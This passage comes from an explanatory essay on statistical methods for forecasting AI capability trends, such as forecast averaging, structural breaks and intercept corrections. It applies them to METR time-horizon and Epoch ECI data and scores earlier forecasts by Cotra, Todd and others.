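*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, gives this formula for AIC and notes that BIC weights work the same way. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data for the ECI, the hinge's BIC was 3.4 lower than the straight line's, so the hinge gets a weight of 85%. The hinge can also be averaged over break dates. Weighting 1 January, 8 April and 12 September 2024 by their likelihoods gives a later slope of 15.6 points a year, close to the 15.5 from the best date alone. Including the straight line's slope of 10.9 at its 15% weight lowers the combined slope to 14.9.

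BIC can't weigh one fitting window against another, because a fit that starts in 2024 has fewer scores to explain than one that starts in 2019. For windows, forecasters can use past forecast errors instead. In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger suggested weights inversely proportional to each method's sum of squared errors. METR's data show how unstable such weights are when the record is short. Both tests below end at the November 2026 horizon of 27 hours, with errors measured in doublings:

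| Forecast starts from | Long window gives | Recent window gives | Weight on recent window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 13 hours | 31 hours | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 19 hours | 90 hours | 8% |

The recent-window fit for o3 used the models available in early 2025, while the one for Opus 4.5 used METR's January 2026 scores. But a forecaster with only one of these tests would have been almost certain of its conclusion, and the two tests support opposite conclusions.

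Researchers have found for decades that a plain average often beats carefully estimated weights, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series, a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. The usual explanation is that estimated weights contain errors, which can reduce accuracy more than the better weights improve it. *Forecast combinations* recommends simple averages when data are scarce or when the series may have changed, and both conditions apply to AI.

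*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ by a surprisingly large amount before the difference between their forecasts is meaningful, because the uncertainty in the underlying models is much larger. Cutting the weight on the ECI hinge from 85% to 50%, with the rest on the straight line, lowers the forecast only from 14.9 points a year to 13.2. A gain of 15 points would then take 13.6 months instead of 12.1.

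Averaging works best when the candidate forecasts err in different directions. METR's three windows all contain the newest models, so a lucky recent score raises all three slopes, and no choice of weights removes that error.

### Breaks that have not happened yet

Averaging over past break dates still assumes that the latest trend will last until the target date. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) drops that assumption. Its model divides a series into regimes, the stretches between breaks, and treats each regime's parameters as a draw from one common distribution. It uses past regimes to estimate how widely the parameters vary, and the lengths of those regimes to estimate how often breaks occur.

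A forecast h steps ahead accounts for every possible number and timing of new breaks. If the chance of staying in the current regime is p at each step, the chance of no break is pʰ. The forecast uses the current parameters with that probability, and otherwise uses new parameters drawn from the common distribution. The current trend therefore gets less weight at longer horizons, and the forecast interval widens faster than it would from noise alone.

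In a 2004 working-paper version, Pesaran and colleagues applied the model to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997 and forecast the next 60 months. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole sample and 2.00 for one fitted to a five-year window. Rates fell sharply after 2000, probably because of another break. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate fell in the extreme tails of the forecast range two-thirds of the time when the forecasts ruled out new breaks, but never with the full model. However, all 60 forecasts started from December 1997, so this is closer to one successful trial than to 60.

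Capability series have too few breaks to support the method. The extended ECI series contains one detected break in about four years. A standard 90% interval for the break rate runs from one in 78 years to more than one a year, and a single break gives almost no information about how much break sizes vary. An AI forecaster can copy the model's structure but has to set the break rate and the variation in break sizes by judgement.

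### Starting from the latest score

The forecaster also has to choose where the line starts. An intercept correction adds some or all of the latest residual to every future value:

forecast = a + bt + c × (latest residual)

The forecast stays on the fitted line when c is 0. When c is 1, it starts from the latest score and keeps the fitted slope, as in the random-walk model.

Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, showed that after a single past shift in level, adding the full residual removes the bias from the forecast. If the level hasn't shifted, the correction adds variance but no bias. For a straight line with independent errors of variance σ², the corrected forecast's error includes the latest model's error as well as the future model's, so its variance is 2σ² instead of σ² and the typical error is 41% larger. Adding only a fraction c of the residual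 leaves some of the bias from a shift but adds less variance. If the shift is as large as the typical noise, the best value of c is one half.

Economic forecasters had made such adjustments for decades before anyone explained why they helped. *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) reports that critics in the 1960s called them "con adjustments".

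The correction makes forecasts worse when the latest score is an outlier, because it carries a one-time error into every later forecast. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tested corrections on forecasts of unemployment, GDP, industrial production and consumer prices. Corrections based on past errors helped in every period that left out the COVID shock of 2020–2022. When the test included those years, the forecasts did best without any correction.

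For Claude Fable 5.2, the outlier forecast makes no correction and has the ECI reaching 190 in May 2028, while the level-shift forecast makes a full correction and moves that date to December 2027. Half a correction gives March 2028. Record-setting models also tend to be luckier than average, so a full correction based on the newest record tends to give dates that are too early. Clements and Hendry mention averaging several recent errors instead. For AI, that average should include strong models that narrowly missed the record.

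Castle and colleagues use the next forecast errors to choose a correction. The error disappears after an outlier, stays about the same size after a level shift and grows after a slope change. They warn that estimating a new slope from one large error can make forecasts worse if the cause was an outlier or a level shift, so a forecaster usually needs two errors to choose the correction.

In their simulations, with 80 observations before the break, two new observations were enough to detect a change more than 90% of the time if the slope changed by at least twice the noise per observation. If the reasoning models' ECI slope doubled, it would rise by about 2.1 points per record, or 1.7 times the usual scatter. Two records would therefore often be enough to detect the change, but less reliably than in the simulations.

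### Three slopes and one target

An example can put these pieces together. The target is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the forecast starts from METR's 27 hours on 20 November 2026. The gap is 6.2 doublings. The forecaster considers three slopes, chosen to cover roughly the range of METR's windows:

| Doublings a year | Doubling time | Weight | Date if the slope lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
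| 2 | 6 months | 25% | December 2029 |
| 3 | 4 months | 50% | December 2028 |
| 4 | 3 months | 25% | June 2028 |

The weighted mean slope is three doublings a year, which gives a forecast of December 2028. The weighted mean of the dates is February 2029. The two forecasts differ because the wait is inversely proportional to the slope. Lowering the middle slope by one doubling a year delays the target by 12 months, while raising it by one brings the target forward by only six.

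Averaging the horizons themselves gives another date, with the mean horizon passing 2,000 hours in October 2028. After two years the three slopes give horizons of 432, 1,728 and 6,912 hours. Their weighted mean is 2,700 hours, most of it from the fastest slope. A forecaster who reports an average therefore has to specify which quantity they averaged.

The forecast also includes a 20% chance each year of a further break, which doubles or halves the slope with equal probability. Only one more break is allowed, to keep the arithmetic simple. The chance that it comes before the target is 38%.

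| | No further break | 20% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | June 2028 | February 2028 |
| Median | December 2028 | December 2028 |
| Mean | February 2029 | March 2029 |
| 95th percentile | December 2029 | December 2030 |

Allowing for a break widens the 90% range from 19 months to 34 without changing the median. For the closer target of 167 hours, the same break risk widens the range only from eight months to nine. The late end of the range moves most because halving the slope can double the remaining wait, while doubling the slope can shorten it by at most half.

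The median is also a safer summary than the mean. If the forecaster gave even a 5% weight to a permanent plateau below the target, the mean date would be infinite, but the median would still be December 2028.

These ranges leave out the scatter of models around each line and the error in the 27-hour starting point. When a forecaster pools whole distributions, the variance of the result is

Σwᵢσᵢ² + Σwᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

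where μᵢ and σᵢ are each candidate's mean and standard deviation, and μ is the pooled mean. If each slope's date had a standard deviation of three months, the pooled figure without a further break would be 7.4 months, mostly from disagreement between the slopes. *Forecast combinations* explains that this extra spread improves calibration when the separate forecasts are overconfident but makes the range too wide when they are already well calibrated. METR's published intervals for the slope omit the scatter between models, so here the extra spread probably helps.

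### Running every combination

A weighted average still gives one answer that depends on the forecaster's weights. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, instead runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. The next table does this for the 2,000-hour target, using METR's three windows, a constant or shrinking doubling time, and two starting points. When the doubling time shrinks, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. The lower starting point, 19 hours, allows for the possibility that METR's longest task times are too high.

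| Data from | Constant, 27 hours | Constant, 19 hours | Shrinking, 27 hours | Shrinking, 19 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | March 2030 | July 2030 | August 2029 | October 2029 |
| 2023 | February 2029 | April 2029 | September 2028 | October 2028 |
| 2024 | May 2028 | July 2028 | February 2028 | March 2028 |

The 12 dates span 29 months. Changing the window from 2019 to 2024 moves the date by 18 to 24 months, while changing the curvature moves it by three to nine months and changing the start moves it by one to three. Because the window has the largest effect, a forecaster with a week to work on the forecast should use it to examine the choice of window.

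The share of combinations that reach the target by some date is not a probability. Adding five more windows that start in 2024 would make early dates look more common without adding any evidence. The analyst still decides which combinations are reasonable and can leave out an inconvenient one.

Fixing the rules before the next model is released limits that freedom. A useful commitment specifies the target, the source of the scores, the windows and their weights, the size of any intercept correction, and what happens if the evaluator replaces the test. The last of these would have mattered in 2026, because METR changed its tasks twice and the old suite could no longer measure the best models by the end of the year.

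### Cotra's forecast and its revision

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. After Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her new guess was over 100 hours.

METR's November figures point to about 35 hours at the end of December. By that estimate, the original median was half a doubling too low, and the revised guess is at least one and a half doublings too high.

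The problem with the revision was its starting point, not its slope. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 at the end of December requires a doubling time of about 108 days, almost exactly the pace METR later measured. A full intercept correction based on Opus 4.6's very uncertain score would give the 100-hour guess.

The change of tasks allows another interpretation. METR's new trend, extended back to November 2025, gives about half of Opus 4.5's old score. If the new tasks caused that whole gap, 35 hours would equal about 67 hours on the old scale, and the revised guess would be closer than the original.

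Cotra also had reasons that did not come from trend lines. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and AI agents had built a browser and a C compiler from precise specifications. She also suspected that month-long projects can be split into shorter pieces, so an AI that could do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger ones. That is an argument for a future break, but the 110-day trend shows no sign of one so far.

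### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because it was unclear in early 2025 which would continue.

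The choice of trend explains most of the error in forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. Extending the trend from there at the old doubling time of 207 days gives 2.4 hours at the end of 2026, and most forecasters expected about three. Models reached three hours in April. Using the 143-day doubling time of models since 2024 instead gives 6.6 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six, which was on track in October.

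The choice of trend can explain only a small part of the error in Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 Todd forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In log-odds, the forecasts imply a gain of about one unit a year, while models gained more than four units a year. Using the faster of the ECI's slopes before and after the 2024 break, instead of their midpoint, speeds up a forecast by only 30%, whereas models improved about four times as fast as Todd forecast.

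Two other causes Todd names are giving too little weight to further acceleration and misreading percentage scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who treats it as two percentage points will expect slow progress just before the benchmark's steep middle section. Todd had also expected a wider gap between problems with known answers and new discoveries. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. No frontier series existed for such problems, so forecasters could not have got that date right by choosing a better window.

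Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. The scenario had assumed that doubling times would keep shrinking. It was meant as the most likely path rather than a median, but its record suggests that a forecaster could overshoot by adding acceleration to an already fast trend.

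In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that predicted no change, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours both rules.

The forecasting errors of 2025 and 2026 support giving the recent slope more weight than most forecasters did, but not all of it. Those errors cover the same 18 months and mostly reflect the same acceleration, so a dozen forecasts that were too slow are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent trials. In the same period, METR's fastest fit projected 90 hours for a date when the measured figure was 27. Extending the latest slope also failed for training compute after 2018 and for DNA sequencing costs after 2011, though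 both fast trends had already lasted at least four years.
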